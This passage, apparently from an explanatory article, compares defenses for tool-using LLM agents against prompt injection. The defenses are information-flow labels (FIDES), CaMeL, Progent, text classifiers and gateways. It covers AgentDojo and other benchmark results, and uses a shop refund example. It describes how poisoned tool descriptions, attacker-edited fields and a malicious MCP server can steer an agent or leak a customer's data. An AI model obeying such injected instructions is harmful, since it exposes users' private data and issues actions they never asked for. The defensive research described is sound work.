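             amount_cents=#get_order_0.price_cents,
             reason=#get_order_0.staff_note)
```

Only the shop may read the note, but the call would send it to the refund company. *R* ⊆ *S* is false, so the host blocks the call before any data leaves.

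Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description could make the planning model choose the wrong refund, and the first rule would accept that choice as trusted. The second rule would still protect the staff note, because the note's label doesn't depend on what led the model to try to send it.

The labels don't stop every inference either. If the agent calls an outside fraud-checking tool only for customers with disputed payments, the tool's operator can infer a dispute from the call itself, whatever the arguments contain. The researchers accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful calls.

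CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines labels with the "code, then execute" pattern. The planning model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, a separate layer runs the program and checks where the data came from at each tool call. The model writes the code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs to know their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to every tool description in its two benchmarks. MCP servers can provide it by publishing an output schema, but many tools can work without one, and a host can't make an outside company write it.

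### What do labels cost?

With its rules switched on, FIDES let no attack succeed in AgentDojo. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three, but the researchers found that these were scoring errors or actions that their policy allowed.) The percentages of ordinary tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed show the price:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
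|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, which is a comparison of the last two columns. Compared with an agent without protection, average task completion falls from about 84 to 50 per cent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better, so some of this loss should shrink as models improve. Other failures are by design, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

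Another reason for the perfect security score is that the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A shop has no list of the fields attackers will use, and one wrong label, such as "trusted" on a note that customers can edit, would let attacks through again.

FIDES needs extra model calls, but its paper doesn't measure them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the added tokens for agents that operate a computer screen. A design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. One based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

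### What did later tests find?

Several 2026 papers ran Progent and CaMeL side by side:

| Test | Progent: attacks that succeeded | Progent: tasks completed | CaMeL: attacks that succeeded | CaMeL: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), on AgentDojo | 3.8% | 60.8% | 0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* (2026), on AgentDojo, one agent model | 11.5% | 78.2% | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| *Kairos*, on AgentDojo, another agent model | 5.4% | 82.1% | 0.4% | 40.4% |
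| *Agent-Sentry* (2026), on Native-Trace Bench | 11.6% | 93.7% | 0.7% | 31.0% |

CaMeL blocked almost every attack in all four rows and completed 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. Progent completed two to three times as many tasks but let through more attacks than its own paper reported. All three papers propose rival systems, so their authors had little reason to tune the older ones, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously. In *Agent-Sentry*, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per task and Progent took 4.3.

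Progent's results depend heavily on the policy and the tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used handwritten policies and reported no successful attacks. While under attack, the agent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of office tasks. On a second benchmark in *Agent-Sentry*, Progent's completion rate fell from 93.7 to 69.2 per cent. The paper attributes this drop to the limits of lists of permitted calls.

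*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an attacker who adapts to Progent succeeds more often. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and adapted ones 2.6 per cent. This supports the claim that Progent is robust, but the experiment was very small (n = 3) and used only one open-weight model.

Both systems did worst in *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted their designs to agents that work through a command-line shell. Neither reduced successful attacks by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent also cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with reported figures. A shell is a single tool whose argument can be almost any command, so rules about tools and values probably give much less control over it. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. The AgentDojo results are more relevant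 to a host that offers narrow tools such as `refund_order`.

AgentDojo can score attacks wrongly. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent booked the hotel the user wanted and quoted a review that mentioned another one. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because it searched the reply for the second hotel's name and found it. The paper's system, TACIT, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without a separate planning model, so the split between planning and reading may not be essential.

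Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands. In a simulated environment, the attack success rate stayed at around 1 per cent. The results show that developers can add Progent to existing software, but they are not evidence that any of these products includes it.

### Classifiers and gateways

A text classifier is easier to install. It reads emails, tool results or tool definitions and flags text that looks like an attack, and the agent's design can stay as it is. *CT0* (2026) compared three such guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks:

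| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First guard model | 4 | 13 |
| Second guard model | 2 | 22 |

The third guard, a filter with fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The second guard model did well both at blocking attacks and at letting the agent complete its tasks, though the test was easy because it used only two fixed attacks. Many text filters have failed once attackers changed their wording to evade them. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the strongest resistance in designs such as CaMeL, which restrict where an argument may come from.

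Classifiers are still useful as an extra layer, though a refund shouldn't depend on one. An attacker has to fool two models instead of one, and a flagged email gives the shop's developers something to investigate.

A gateway between client and server can apply the same rules to every host in a company, including badly configured ones. But it doesn't have the conversation, so it can't check whether the support worker asked for A-1842 or A-1907 unless the host passes that information along.

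There is little evidence on how much gateways help. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested one on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Both of the 2026 models it tested resisted every attack without the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to stop. But the gateway's strict list of permitted payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and task completion fell from 100 to 80 per cent. *aiAuthZ* reports this as a net loss on that test. A shop would have the same problem if its gateway allowed refunds only to previously used cards.

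### What the host never receives

All of these safeguards act on data that passes through the host. No rule or label can apply to an injected `staff_id`, because the host never has the value.

The host also cannot block what the server does after the call arrives. Approval, rules and labels would not have stopped the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent, because the server added the extra address later. To apply the rule *R* ⊆ *S*, the host has to decide for itself who is in *R*. It can list the recipient and the email service, but it cannot discover that the server also sends the text to somebody else.

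A developer can allow for this by assuming that the operator of an outside server can read everything the server receives and share it with others. For the mug, the host would send the refund company only "A-1842", 1850 and "damaged". The company could still sell those three values or issue the refund twice, but it wouldn't have the customer's phone number or the note about her disputed payments.
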